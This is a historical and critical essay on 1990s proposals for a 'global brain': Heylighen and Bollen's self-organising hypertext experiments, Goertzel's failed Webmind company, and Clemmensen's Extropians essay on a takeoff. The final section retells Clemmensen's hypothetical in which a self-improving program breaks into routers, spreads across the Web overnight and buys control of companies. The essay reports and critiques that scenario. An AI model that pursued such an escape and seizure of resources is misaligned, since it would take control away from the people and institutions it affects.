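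Mayer-Kress and Barczys do suggest a sign to watch for. When an animal perceives something, large groups of its nerve cells briefly fire in step, and one theory holds that this binds features such as shape and movement into a single perception. They expect similar bursts of synchronised activity on the Internet, though they admit it isn't clear what this would mean. It could be a pattern in the traffic or many people having the same idea at once. Either could happen whenever a big news story broke, so the sign would be hard to distinguish from ordinary online activity.

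Their best example, also in a footnote, is the solution of RSA-129, a code-breaking problem that people had thought unsolvable. Some 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries solved it in 1994, working with students at MIT. This was an achievement of the network, but the volunteers mostly contributed computer time to a calculation that the organisers had already divided up. The example supports the idea that the Internet could pool processing power, and has little to do with a collective mind.

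In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen later complained that none of the proposals he had read, including one by the mathematician Ben Goertzel, clearly explained how the network would learn, think or solve problems. He and Bollen set out their own answer in two papers for a 1996 conference in Vienna.

### Links that grow stronger with use

*The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (Heylighen and Bollen, 1996) compares hyperlinks to mental associations. A link takes a reader from a page on cats to a page on mice much as the thought of a cat brings mice to mind. But associations change with experience, whereas a link on the Web changed only when somebody edited the page. That editor could know only a tiny part of a network of millions of documents, so the Web grew quickly without becoming better organised.

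The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that when two nerve cells are active at nearly the same time, the connection between them grows stronger. *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (Bollen and Heylighen, 1996) applies this rule to pages, with a reader's visit in place of a cell's activity. Every link has a strength, and each page lists its links from strongest to weakest. Whenever a reader follows a link from page A to page B, its strength increases by 1.

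This frequency rule can only strengthen links that readers can already find, so two other rules introduce new ones. Under the transitivity rule, a reader who goes from A to B and then to C adds 0.5 to a direct link from A to C. Under the symmetry rule, a reader who goes from A to B adds 0.3 to the link from B back to A. Bollen and Heylighen call the values 0.5 and 0.3 largely arbitrary. They compare the process to evolution, in which transitivity and symmetry supply the variation and readers do the selecting.

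Suppose a small website has four pages, headed Dogs, Animals, Vets and Illness. Each page lists the other three, and all the links start at zero. Two readers go from Dogs to Animals and on to Vets, and another goes from Illness to Vets. The links now have these strengths:

| Link | Source of its strength | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs → Animals | two readers used it (2 × 1) | 2.0 |
| Animals → Vets | two readers used it (2 × 1) | 2.0 |
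| Illness → Vets | one reader used it (1 × 1) | 1.0 |
| Dogs → Vets | transitivity (2 × 0.5) | 1.0 |
| Animals → Dogs | symmetry (2 × 0.3) | 0.6 |
| Vets → Animals | symmetry (2 × 0.3) | 0.6 |
| Vets → Illness | symmetry (1 × 0.3) | 0.3 |

Nobody clicked from Dogs to Vets, but that link is now as strong as the one from Illness to Vets. Each time a later reader uses this shortcut, it gains a full point, and it can become the first half of a longer shortcut. Other links will overtake it if readers ignore it.

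Together, the rules also produce links that no single rule could. If another reader goes from Animals to Vets and then follows the new link to Illness, transitivity adds 0.5 to a link from Animals to Illness. Animals and Illness become connected because both lead to Vets, although no reader has gone directly from one to the other.

### Questions that spread through the Web

Suppose somebody now searches the site for "dog" and "illness", and the Vets page contains neither word. A search engine of the time would miss the page. Spreading activation starts at the pages that match and passes activation along their links. Let Dogs and Illness each start with one unit, and let each page divide its activation among its links in proportion to their strength. Dogs has links of 2.0 and 1.0, so it sends 0.67 to Animals and 0.33 to Vets. Illness has one link and sends its whole unit to Vets. Vets therefore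 receives 1.33, twice as much as Animals. Without the shortcut from Dogs to Vets, the two pages would have tied at one unit each.

Heylighen and Bollen give the example of a dog that keeps licking the mirror. Its worried owner searches for "dog", "licking" and "mirror", but the only relevant document is about animals that like to touch glass surfaces. Activation would spread from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass", and would pick out the document that mentions all three. They expected practically the whole of human knowledge to be on the Web within a few years, so that agents could find the answer to almost any question that had an answer somewhere.

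These agents were to be small programs that travelled from computer to computer on a user's behalf. An agent that reached a page with several promising links would split into copies, each carrying a share of its activation, and copies that met on the same page would add their shares together. Copying would stop when the shares fell below a cut-off, because agents might otherwise overrun the network like viruses. Heylighen and Bollen compare the agents to thoughts because the agents could combine ideas that had not been associated before.

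In the next stage, which Heylighen and Bollen call "metarationality", the Web would discover rules that nobody had entered. If most of the mirror-licking dogs on record also had a certain nervous disease, the Web might infer that the licking was a symptom. They list several techniques that could do this, including statistics and genetic algorithms, but concede that nobody had yet integrated them.

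Finally, users would connect to the network more directly, at first through portable wireless devices and speech recognition, and later perhaps through implants that read signals from the nerves. A thought could then begin in somebody's head, continue on the Web as an agent, and return with more information. The Web would also look for gaps and contradictions in its knowledge, identify the people most likely to understand each problem, and send them questions. Heylighen and Bollen thought the Web would become a "brain of brains" once enough people took part.

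### The experiment with 150 nouns

Bollen and Heylighen tested the learning rules on very simple pages. Each page had as its title one of the 150 most frequent nouns in a standard collection of English texts, and listed ten other nouns below it. The reader chose the one most closely associated with the title, or asked for ten more. The instructions, which survive on Principia Cybernetica's page *The Adaptive Hypertext Experiment*, ask people to be sensible and not, for example, to go from "dog" to "socks" just because their father hated dogs and wore red socks.

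The researchers invited people through newsgroups and mailing lists, and ran the experiment twice in 1995. The first run used frequency and transitivity, and the second, three months later, added symmetry. They report just over 600 participants in each run, but give the number as several thousand in the same paper's summary. Even the lower figure is an estimate. In a later account, *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, they explain that the server received about 4,600 requests in the first run and at least 6,000 in the second, and that a typical visitor made about ten choices. Those figures imply that the first run had closer to 460 visitors than 600.

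All the links began with tiny random strengths, so the first lists were nonsense. For example, "mind" led to "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After 600 choices across the network, "thought" and "idea" had reached the top of the list for "mind", where they stayed. By 2,500 choices, most words had links to a group of related ones. The rules for creating new links had clearly helped, since at least six of the 20 strongest links in the second run gained strength from transitivity or symmetry before readers began to choose them.

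A cluster analysis of the second network found nine groups of closely connected words. One is a coherent set of words about time: "age", "time", "century", "day", "evening", "moment", "period", "week" and "year". The researchers named the groups themselves, and on a page about the analysis Bollen and Heylighen describe at least five of them, such as Time and Space, as categories "in the Kantian sense". Word associations are weak support for that conclusion, and the nine groups contain only 83 of the 150 words.

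The group that Bollen and Heylighen called Intimacy shows more plainly what the network had learnt. It puts "girl", "woman" and "wife" with "love" and "bed", while "boy" and "man" are in a different group with "life" and "health". The network had absorbed its readers' associations, good and bad, as the researchers had designed it to do. But they also expected the "collective wisdom" of all users to make the Web more reliable than any index a few people could compile, and popular associations can be unreliable.

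The results were much weaker for words that few readers reached. Some words happened to have many incoming links, which brought in more readers and strengthened those links. In the first run almost every path ended in one cluster of abstract words, and the rest of the network had little chance to learn. Symmetry reduced this "attractor effect" in the second run, because each strong link into the cluster created a weaker link out of it. On the real Web the problem could be worse, since some sites are far more popular than others.

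Listing links in order of strength also influences the choices being recorded. Readers tend to pick from the top, and only about one in four asked for a second list, so an early accident might have become permanent. Bollen and Heylighen checked for this by comparing the two runs, which had different readers and different random starts. The groups overlapped by 76%, and the final link strengths had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no relation. The agreement is reasonable, but accidents could still have had a large effect, and Bollen and Heylighen accept that two runs can't settle the question.

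Both networks almost stopped changing after the first few thousand choices. This may be partly because their links already matched their readers' associations, but the arithmetic would have slowed the changes anyway. One more point can reorder a list whose links have strengths of 2 and 3, but not one whose links have strengths of 200 and 300. Links never lost strength, so a Web that worked this way would also be slow to adapt when a subject changed.

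### A simulated reader, and Los Alamos

The experiment had no independent record of its readers' associations, so it couldn't show how accurately the network had copied them. For a 1997 follow-up, *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web*, Bollen and Heylighen replaced the readers with a program that chose links by consulting a fixed map of associations. The program trained 20 new networks, making 3,000 choices for each. The finished networks had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another and 0.82 with the program's map.

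The simulation is somewhat circular, because the map came from the networks in the original experiment. Bollen and Heylighen reply that any well-structured map would have served, since they only wanted to know whether the rules could copy one. That seems right. The rules can copy a consistent reader quite well, but people are less consistent. The practical point of the plan was to make searching faster, but the simulation doesn't show that anybody finds information faster in the resulting network, and the noun experiments didn't measure search speed.

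They did try searching the noun network by spreading activation. In an online demonstration, *Finding words through spreading activation*, "paper" and "education" together lead to "book", and "car" and "town" lead to "road". Heylighen thought it played a television word-guessing game about as well as a human, within the limits of its 150 words, but he gave no scores.

Bollen and Heylighen (1994) originally planned to go from nouns to pages of text and then perhaps to the project's own website. Extending this to the whole Web would have been much harder. When a reader followed a link, the browser sent the new site the address of the previous page, which is enough for symmetry. Transitivity also needs the page before that, so the protocol that all browsers and servers use would have had to change. Unlike with nouns, a link to a real page may look promising and lead to rubbish, so a click is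 weak evidence that the page was useful. Bollen and Heylighen suggested rewarding a link only if the reader stayed on the new page for a while.

Part of the work moved to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where Joslyn, Bollen and the computer scientist Luis Rocha formed a team. According to Principia Cybernetica's *PCP Research on Intelligent Webs*, by 1999 they were combining the Brussels learning rules with Rocha's TalkMine system to recommend documents in a digital library called the Library Without Walls. This was a sensible use of the method, but much more modest than building a global brain.

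### From a better memory to a mind

The experiments support the first part of the plan, a memory that reorganises itself as people use it. Bollen and Heylighen point out that a brain also uses its knowledge to guide behaviour and corrects that knowledge when the behaviour fails, whereas the Web only stored information. Their rules add a kind of correction, since unpopular links fall down the list, but they correct only the guess about where readers want to go. If a page on canine diseases is wrong and everybody reads it, its links still grow stronger.

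Calling the agents "thoughts" overstates what the mechanism does. An agent starts work because a user has asked something, and it reports back to that user, so its purpose comes from outside the network. Advocates of a collective mind could reply that users are part of that mind, so their purposes belong to it. But the Web would then be helping many people pursue separate purposes, as libraries do, and the whole would still have no goal of its own.

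Rule discovery would be a bigger step, but it can't be done with link strengths. To learn that mirror-licking is a symptom, a program has to recognise that a hundred differently worded reports describe the same behaviour and the same disease. It also needs data on dogs that nobody wrote about. Owners of healthy dogs have little reason to report a licked mirror, so the records could show a strong connection with disease where none exists. A scientist would examine some healthy dogs. The plan comes closest to this when the Web detects missing information and sends a question to an expert, because the network would then be selecting what information to collect.

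Heylighen had seen the difficulty by January 1995, when he wrote in the first version of the plan, *From World-Wide Web to Super-Brain*, that linking people's brains through the Web was not enough. He argued that something also had to steer and coordinate their thoughts, and that it would need a model of how new knowledge develops and which knowledge is worth keeping. He and Bollen had the fewest results to show for this part of the plan, although it would most deserve to be called a mind.

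The Brussels researchers thought the Web could overcome two problems that had made earlier artificial intelligence disappointing. First, a program needs an enormous number of common-sense facts, and they expected millions of users to supply these without being asked. Second, earlier researchers had tried to write knowledge down as exact rules, whereas a web of associations can be vague and depend on context. Both points seem fair, but the users' facts would arrive as text written for other people, and a network that records only which pages go together can't interpret that text.

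### Selfishness and competition

Heylighen and Bollen admitted that people's evolved selfishness and competitiveness were fundamental obstacles to a social organism. They thought knowledge might be an exception, because a person who shares a fact still has it. The Web could also require anyone who wanted answers to supply some in exchange. Businesses would provide useful pages to attract customers, and academics would do so to build their reputations.

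Heylighen and Bollen acknowledge limits to this exception. One is information that controls access to something scarce, presumably such as the location of an oil field. They also discuss copyright and patents, which reward people for restricting what they know, and hope that the network will make it practical for many readers to each pay an author a very small amount. They don't claim to know how conflicting goals and values would merge into a common good, and write that "huge obstacles remain".

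Competition also affects the learning rules. The rules count every click equally, so a shopkeeper could promote the shop's pages by repeatedly clicking to them from popular pages. Nobody in the noun experiment had anything to gain by promoting a word such as "table", but on a commercial Web a good position in a list is worth money. The system would therefore need some way to tell readers from people posing as readers.

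In July 1996 Heylighen took a hopeful view of competition between ideas in *Meme Cooperation on the Net*, a message to an online forum. The message argues that people tend to adopt whatever most of those around them believe, so each group becomes uniform while separate groups drift apart. On the Web, he reasoned, everyone can communicate with everyone, so there are no separate groups, and the likely result is a shared world culture. He limits this claim to ideas that are otherwise equally good, such as technical standards. But the conclusion depends on whom people actually listen to, and they may not listen to everyone they can reach. The message also notes that competing documents tend not to link to each other, which is how separate groups would form.

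### Search engines and recommendations

In 1998 two methods appeared that also extracted knowledge from the Web's links. PageRank, which Google used, gives a page a high score if many pages with high scores link to it. HITS, by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, scores each page separately as a source and as a list of sources. In both methods, pages repeatedly pass value along their links until the scores stabilise. This resembles spreading activation, and all these methods rely on judgements that people made for other reasons.

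PageRank and HITS use the links that authors put in their pages, whereas the Brussels rules use the paths that readers take. Heylighen's Principia Cybernetica page *Web Connectivity Analysis* calls the two newer methods static because they don't make the Web adapt to its use. A search engine could use PageRank to identify the Vets page as important, but PageRank would never put a link to it on the Dogs page, as the Brussels rules could. Heylighen suggested combining the approaches by running the same calculation on link strengths that readers had trained.

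PageRank was much more practical, however, because a company could copy the Web's pages and do all the calculations on its own computers, without a new protocol or anyone else's cooperation. The Brussels plan needed servers all over the world to exchange information about their visitors.

John Jones of West Virginia University objects in *Creating Networks Through Search* that PageRank finds well-connected pages, which aren't always good ones. A crowd's combined judgement works best when its members are diverse and judge independently, and Jones also argues that PageRank doesn't allow them enough independence. This second objection applies to the learning Web too, perhaps more strongly, because each reader chooses from a list that earlier readers have ordered.

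Recommender systems resemble the Brussels plan more closely. In collaborative filtering, a program finds people whose past choices resemble yours and suggests what they liked. Like the Brussels rules, it learns from choices that people were making anyway. But the noun network pooled the choices of all its readers, so everyone who looked up "mind" at a given moment saw the same list. In 1997 Bollen and Heylighen proposed a compromise in which each user would train a small personal network, and a page would order its links by combining that network with the collective one. By 1999 Heylighen was presenting one of his methods for calculating link strengths as a generalisation of collaborative filtering.

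Recommender systems show that, as Heylighen and Bollen believed, people's choices contain knowledge that no individual wrote down. But hardly anyone thinks a shop's list of suggested books is part of a mind, and the learning Web differed from recommender systems more in ambition than in mechanism.

### Ants, committees and later claims

In 1999 Heylighen changed the emphasis from brains to groups. *Collective Intelligence and its Implementation on the Web* defines a group as collectively intelligent if it finds more or better solutions than all its members would find working separately. Heylighen doubts that many human groups meet this standard. Committees of able people often do little better than their members would alone, because specialists misunderstand one another, only one person can speak at a time, and nobody listens to the lowest-ranking members.

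Ants do better with far less intelligence. An ant that has found food leaves a trail of scent on its way home, other ants follow the trail and add to it, and in time the colony has a map of its surroundings that no single ant carries. Heylighen wanted weighted links to do the same for people, so that readers would improve a shared map just by using it, without having to meet. He acknowledged that this was far off, writing that the Internet so far seemed only to have sped up existing social processes. Ants' trails also evaporate when nobody uses them, and the noun experiment had no equivalent. Principia Cybernetica's *Learning Webs* describes a later version of the rules, which reduces the reward as the gap between two visits grows and takes account of how interesting readers found each page, but still does not make unused links fade.

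Nick Gotts of the Macaulay Land Use Research Institute in Aberdeen, who reviewed the paper, raised a more basic doubt. Intelligence means solving problems, and a problem exists only for something with goals. A firm or a committee may have definite goals, but it isn't obvious that a whole society does. In the paper, Heylighen answers by adding up what individuals want into a collective preference, as a market adds up demand. But a market can have a huge demand for both cigarettes and cures for lung cancer, and it would be odd to call such a market a single agent with a problem to solve.

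Heylighen's later writing relies less on his own algorithms and more on systems built by others. In the 2011 history of the idea, he points to wikis, social networks, tagging, online markets and collaborative filtering, and notes that the Web now alerts people to things that may interest them without their having to look. To him it appears "as if the net is turning into a nervous system for humanity". These services do much of what he and Bollen wanted from a learning Web, on a far larger scale than 150 nouns. But they mostly serve the separate aims of their users and owners, so Gotts's question about whose problems the whole network is solving remains open.

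## Webmind, a company that tried to build an Internet intelligence

Ben Goertzel thought that to become a mind, the Web would need programs that could recognise patterns and act on them, as well as better links. He started a company, Webmind Inc., to write these programs. In 1996 he had put a proposal online for a "WorldWideBrain", which Heylighen describes as a massively parallel intelligence emerging from a worldwide community of intelligent programs, or agents. Heylighen found the proposal unclear at the time, but in 2002 he named Goertzel, along with himself and Bollen, as apparently the first researchers to propose concrete technology for a brain-like Internet. By then Webmind had grown to 130 people and gone out of business.

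### The case for using the whole Web

In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from about the same time, Goertzel argues that AI's most serious problem was scale. The best computers were "nowhere near as powerful as a chicken's brain", so when a method failed on them, nobody could tell whether it would have worked on a larger one. Building one enormous machine wouldn't help for long. If engineers began wiring together 100,000 of the best chips in 1996 and finished in 1999, and chips doubled in speed every eighteen months, the finished machine would match only 25,000 new chips, and by 2002 only about 6,000. The Internet avoids this problem because its users keep buying new computers at their own expense.

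This is a good argument for the hardware claim, but it leaves out that the 100,000 chips would have had fast connections and a single owner, while the Internet's computers had neither.

Goertzel also wanted the Web itself to be the mind, rather than a large computer for an AI to run on. He distinguished this World Wide Brain from agents that merely live on the Web and run errands there. He argued that a random collection of clever agents was no more likely to form a mind than pieces of cortex connected at random. He joined Heylighen's mailing list on the global brain and found that most members expected commercial software to make the Web intelligent without help from theorists. Goertzel wanted to guide the process, though he also wrote in his essay that a Web mind might soon emerge "in spite of our collective lack of effort". That seems hard to reconcile with his view that a mind needs so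 much organisation.

He expected the Web mind to be separate from people at first, with people interacting with it through their computers. Later they would merge with it, perhaps through implants or by moving their minds into computers. The plan starts from the hardware claim and ends with a strong version of the collective claim.

### Agents that create other agents

The design came from Goertzel's theory of mind, the "psynet model", which treats a mind as a large population of agents that look for patterns in one another. When agents find a pattern, they can create a new agent to represent it, and others can then find patterns that involve the new one. Goertzel calls the agents "magicians" because they transform and create each other. A single magician soon disappears, but a group can last if its members keep recreating one another. For example, magicians A and B might produce C, B and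 C produce A, and A and C produce B. Goertzel thought memories, ideas and even the self were groups of this kind.

The software implemented the theory using nodes, links and "wanderers". A node might stand for a document, a word, a series of prices or a category. Wanderers were small programs that moved from node to node and linked related ones. Activation spread along the links, as in the Brussels plan, and the most active nodes received the most computing time.

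Suppose the system read a report of a strike at a copper mine. It would create a node for the report, and the node's wanderers might link it to reports of earlier strikes and to a series of copper prices. If prices had usually risen after a strike, the system could create another node for that pattern and use it when the next report arrived. The Brussels link strengths could record that readers often went from strikes to copper prices, but not how the two were related.

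The designers also gave the system the goal of answering its users' questions well, and they expected it to develop other goals. This partly answers Gotts's question about whose problems a global brain would solve, though the first goal still came from the users.

### From office networks to the Internet

Nobody controls the whole Web, so nobody could install such a program on all of it. Goertzel therefore planned to start with individual websites, called "MindSites", and let them connect. Each site would keep a rough summary of its neighbours' contents to guide its agents' searches. It would also infer how its neighbours represented it from the pages they sent. Goertzel's own website had theories of mind, science fiction and material about the actress Julie Delpy, so different neighbours would have formed very different images of it. The site would sort these images into a few "subselves",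 each with its own way of handling requests. This would be useful, but the word "self" overstates it, since a shopkeeper who remembers what each regular customer likes has much the same information.

The company's design also had to allow for slow connections. Computers in one office, joined by fast cable, could work together as a single Webmind. Ordinary Internet links were too slow for that, so the Webminds in different companies would be more like a society, exchanging questions and agents until faster connections let them merge. A larger pool of weaker machines would do background work through Webworld, which Goertzel describes in *Digital Intuition* as a peer-to-peer network of miniature Webmind engines, in which computers communicate directly with each other. *Webworld* (Goertzel and Bugaj, 2002) introduces it through "artificial life", the study of programs that move around and interact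 but lack complex reasoning and language.

Under the company's own design, most of the Internet's computing power could not yet belong to a single mind because the connections were too slow. This considerably weakens the claim in Goertzel's book *Creating Internet Intelligence* that the Internet already "contains all the computational firepower needed" for a distributed system that surpasses human intelligence in many ways.

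In a review of *Creating Internet Intelligence*, Reschke admires the vision but objects that the book neglects evolution, which might affect how a population of adapting agents develops. The objection seems important for a system meant to spread across the Internet. If agents can copy themselves, those that spread well may become the most common even if they answer questions badly.

### Building the engine

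Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, came across Goertzel's writing on the Web in late 1996, and she and Goertzel incorporated the company as Intelligenesis Corporation in August 1997. Its first market was finance. According to a trade-press report by Rogers, the company's pitch was that banks already had programs to crunch numbers, and Webmind would read the news as well.

According to Goertzel's *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), Pazer's family provided the first money in early 1998, enough for a few months. A *Wall Street Journal* column then attracted wealthy readers, and a small Chicago venture capital firm invested in early 1999. Goertzel recalls one of its partners telling potential investors that if the company failed, "at least you can tell people you were in on a really interesting swindle". Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange at the Swiss bank UBS, became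 chief executive in mid-1999 and brought in his own and his associates' money. Goertzel gives no total for the funding. At one point the company had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil.

The AI took much longer than Goertzel had expected. A 1994 prototype did little before running out of memory. The first serious version, begun in 1997, found correlations between trends in the news and movements in the markets. But it also showed that making the program work across several machines was a big job, and that a small set of agents would never be clever enough, so the team thought it would need billions of them.

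In late summer 1998 the team began building specialised modules for reasoning, language, motivation and other abilities, rather than continuing to rely mainly on general-purpose agents to organise themselves. Goertzel compares these modules to the specialised wiring that human brains have at birth. The comparison is fair, but the change meant that the programmers had to supply much of the structure that, according to the original theory, would emerge on its own. By late 1999 the modules had outgrown the original software, and the Brazilian office led a rewrite of its core.

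Language was the hardest part. The engine couldn't learn English well from patterns in texts alone, so the team added grammatical rules from linguists' databases and then planned to teach it like a child. "Baby Webmind" would share a simple world of files and folders with its teachers. It might understand moving house by comparing it to moving a file between directories. This part was not yet working when the company closed.

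Version 0.5, finished at the start of 2001, was the first to combine all the modules. It had millions of nodes and billions of links, and ran across many machines, but it was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. It also had hundreds of settings that affected one another, such as how speculative its reasoning should be. Even twenty settings with two values each have more than a million combinations, and testing a small sample of them on such a slow system would take a long time.

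In March 2001 Goertzel predicted that Webmind's engine would hold highly intelligent conversations within one to three years, and would be improving its own program one to three years after that. This was close to I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. The following month Webmind Inc. announced that bankruptcy was "extremely likely", and said that it had scheduled an AI with human-level intelligence for completion in mid-2002.

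### What the company sold

The products were much simpler than the engine. The Market Predictor used news and prices to forecast financial markets. Goertzel says it tested well but was almost impossible to sell, because investors had met too many people who wrongly believed they could predict the market. The company eventually set up a small fund to trade with it.

The Classification System sorted documents into categories. Its customers included the American office of a large Swiss bank and a firm called NetCurrents, which used it to summarise what people were saying about companies online. Goertzel puts its accuracy at 98%, against 40–60% for competing products, but doesn't describe the test. Both products used techniques or code from the AI project, but neither needed the complete engine or a global brain, so their success or failure is weak evidence about the larger plan.

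### Why Webmind failed

The company's immediate problem was money. As the dot-com boom ended, many potential customers were laying off staff, and larger firms put off buying software. An overseas media company that had agreed to invest pulled out after eight months of negotiations. Part of a replacement deal then fell through after a minor scandal involving one of the investors. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001.

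Goertzel believes the media company's money would have saved Webmind, but he also blames Webmind's mistakes. Its marketing was weak, and for a long time it didn't charge customers for the weeks or months its engineers spent helping them use the software. In hindsight, he would have looked for five years of funding at the start.

This plausibly explains why the company closed when it did, but not why three years of funded work had not produced a thinking machine. With another year's money, the team would still have had an engine that was too slow to teach. The boom had helped Webmind, since few investors would have paid for such a project at any other time.

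Slow hardware was part of the difficulty. If the engine needed to run between 100 and 1,000 times faster, and chips doubled in speed every eighteen months, better chips alone would have taken ten to fifteen years to provide that speed. But much of the slowness came from the software. The system had more than 750,000 lines of Java code, and one of the Brazilian engineers rewrote its most critical thought processes in about 5,000 lines of C, a faster language. Goertzel expected this and other changes to make the engine several orders of magnitude faster. That would have allowed the teaching to begin, though the teaching might still have failed.

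The design looks like the deeper problem. Two of Goertzel's colleagues found the engine too complicated and left to build simpler thinking machines. One of them expected to finish in three months, so people who doubted the design were not always more cautious about the task. Staff who were less involved in the AI work were annoyed that it had taken so much time and money, while the engineers working on it felt that success was close.

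Goertzel compares the Webmind team to one whose funding ends just as it is about to put the nosecone on the world's first rocket. But rocket engineers can calculate whether a finished rocket should fly, whereas the Webmind team couldn't use the psynet model to calculate whether the finished engine would think. By Goertzel's own account, the model was a conceptual framework compatible with a vast number of AI systems.

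Webmind's failure doesn't refute the model, since another system based on it might have worked, but it is evidence against Goertzel's timetable and against the hope that enough computers could make up for not knowing how to write the program. The company tested that hope only in a limited way, on its own machines. It closed before it could test whether separate Webminds would form a larger intelligence across the Internet, or whether people would become part of it. The failure also doesn't rule out a mind forming on the Internet unplanned, but if about 45 people couldn't organise agents into a mind on purpose, there is less reason to expect one to form by accident.

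Several dozen of the AI staff kept working without pay after Webmind closed. According to Goertzel's *Cognitive Bioscience Business Plan Executive Summary* (2001), about a dozen former employees had formed a start-up by June 2001 to analyse gene and protein data with an AI technology called Biomind. Goertzel is now a leading developer of OpenCog, a software framework for general AI, and chief executive of SingularityNET, which he founded to distribute AI data through blockchains, according to the Wikipedia article *Ben Goertzel*.

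## Dan Clemmensen's 1996 essay on a Singularity that starts online

Dan Clemmensen thought that one programmer with the right software could start a superhuman intelligence in a night. *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996), dated 20 April, describes step by step how that intelligence would grow by using the Internet. It is an early account of a takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman intelligence. He put the essay on his own website and defended it on the Extropians mailing list.

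### The Extropians and their list

The Extropians wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and most other human limits. They took their name from "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy. The Observer (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, scientists, philosophy graduates and libertarians. The philosopher Max More edited their magazine, *Extropy*, which first appeared in 1988, and ran the Extropy Institute.

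Perry Metzger, a computer-security specialist, started the mailing list in 1991. Subscribers argued about the magazine's subjects, from life extension to machine intelligence. By March 1997, according to More (1997) in *Extropy Institute information*, the list was the Institute's most popular service and the magazine was about to move from print to the Web. *A double feature on the extropians* names the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky among the group's prominent members. All three wrote to the list in 1996.

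Somebody may have described a takeoff on the Internet before Clemmensen did, in messages that outsiders can't read. Luke Muehlhauser, who compiled a timeline of ideas about AI risk, says that subscribers to the extropians mailing list had agreed to keep messages from before 1998 private, though the public archives go back to 1996. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a 2026 post introducing a searchable copy, counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over some eight years. Clemmensen called his own essay lost in January 2002, and it survives because the novelist Damien Broderick had kept a copy.

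### From a dormitory to the stock exchange

Clemmensen's scenario begins with one person and a computer. The person sets goals, recognises patterns and makes decisions. The computer stores and retrieves information, calculates, and shows the results as a moving picture that the person can take in quickly. Clemmensen had noticed how fast children make decisions in flight-simulation games. He thought that an ordinary screen, a joystick and a microphone would probably be enough hardware, and that only the software was missing.

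Together, the person and the computer would be slightly better at designing technology than the most creative human. They would use this ability to improve their software, which would help them improve it again. Within a few hours at most, the program would probably be running on every computer on the Internet, as efficiently as possible. Clemmensen calls the result the ">Web", using the mathematical sign for "greater than".

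The >Web would then need machinery, so it would buy control of suitable companies, order automated machine tools, and use them to make more tools and computers. Clemmensen thought this would take a planner of human intelligence between a few days and three weeks, and that the >Web might need only hours. It could then build "assemblers", the machines Drexler had proposed that would put things together atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Clemmensen declined to predict what would follow, though he suggested the resulting entity might turn the Sun into a neutron star to get a faster computer.

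In October 1996 Clemmensen sent the list a livelier version. An MIT student is up at 2 a.m., drinking Jolt Cola instead of revising for an English exam. He connects a decision-support program to a knowledge base and a graphical display, and first tests the system by having it improve itself. He then improves his operating system and takes over the workstations in his dormitory. At about four he breaks into the campus routers, and by six the program is running on the whole Web. By the end of the trading day he controls a collection of companies.

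Clemmensen preferred this route to pure AI because it required no breakthrough in understanding how people think. Programmers could develop the tools gradually, and each improvement would be useful immediately. AI research looked to him "almost entirely academic", though he admitted that he was an outsider. He was also sceptical of brain implants, because nobody had shown that a better connection would release untapped potential in the brain. His plan is therefore a form of intelligence amplification that relies much less on surgery than Vinge's.

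### Whether the Web would wake up

The essay makes the hardware claim. Clemmensen was fairly clear about this in July 1998, when he wrote that the superintelligence was "not purely an emergent phenomenon of the net". It would begin with a programmer and a set of development tools, and the network would be its raw material.

Clemmensen dismissed the collective claim. He thought a large group was not much more intelligent than its most intelligent member, because members often spend the time they save by sharing routine work on communicating. Heylighen made a similar complaint about committees, but hoped that software could solve the problem. By May 1998 Clemmensen had softened his view, and allowed that a small laboratory group or even an Internet mailing list might start the process.

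His language could still suggest the awakening claim. In October 1997 a subscriber called EvMick asked the list what "Singularity" meant, saying he didn't remember anything in Vinge's paper about the Web becoming intelligent. Clemmensen replied that the paper contained nothing like that, since Vinge's work predated the Web, and recommended the novella *True Names* instead. He added that somebody would build the right software, "and the web will wake up and take over", where "wake up" means only that a program starts running.

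The next day Gregory Sullivan, writing from Johns Hopkins University, corrected them both by quoting Vinge's sentence about large networks and their users. He also cited an older example, Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein", in which the world's telephone system becomes conscious and every telephone rings at once. Nobody in the story sets out to build a mind, which makes it a pure example of the awakening claim.

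The exchange suggests that the 1990s proposals influenced one another less than their similarity implies. Clemmensen used Vinge's word in his title and had spent eighteen months promoting a Singularity that starts on the Internet. Yet he had forgotten, or never noticed, that Vinge had proposed one. *True Names*, in which a program grows on a network, may have influenced him more than Vinge's paper did.

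### What sets the speed of self-improvement

In September 1996 Hanson questioned the second stage, in which the entity rewrites its own software, by comparing it to the world economy. He argued that economists understand the basics of an economy and can improve it, but good changes are hard to find and most of them help only a little. Clemmensen answered that engineers understand computers far better than anyone understands the economy. He said computing capacity had doubled every eighteen months for thirty years, so "good changes are not hard to find".

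Hanson accepted the trend but denied that it depended much on how clever the researchers were. If it did, firms would pay a higher premium for the cleverest, and if it depended on the number of researchers, firms would hire many more. He thought that good ideas were plentiful and that the real expense was the "grunge work" of trying them out. How much of that work got done depended on the size of the computer market. Hanson therefore expected AI to raise the rate of growth, but not suddenly.

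Clemmensen's entity starts out only modestly cleverer than the cleverest person, which is close to the range that Hanson's evidence about hiring covers, though that evidence can't show what a vastly superhuman engineer would achieve. The thirty-year trend is also poor support for a takeoff in one night, because it came from thousands of engineers and a series of new factories. Clemmensen sometimes exaggerated the trend. In 1998 he told the list that twenty more years of it would multiply computers' capabilities by a million, but one doubling every eighteen months would multiply them by about ten thousand.

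Hanson had also asked why a superintelligence would understand itself any better than people understand themselves. Clemmensen replied that nobody understands the brain, but engineers understand computers, so an entity with a computer inside it could redesign that part. This seems right, but it exposes a weakness in the plan. The entity could redesign the computer that does its storage and arithmetic, but it would still rely on the student's unchanged brain to recognise patterns and make decisions.

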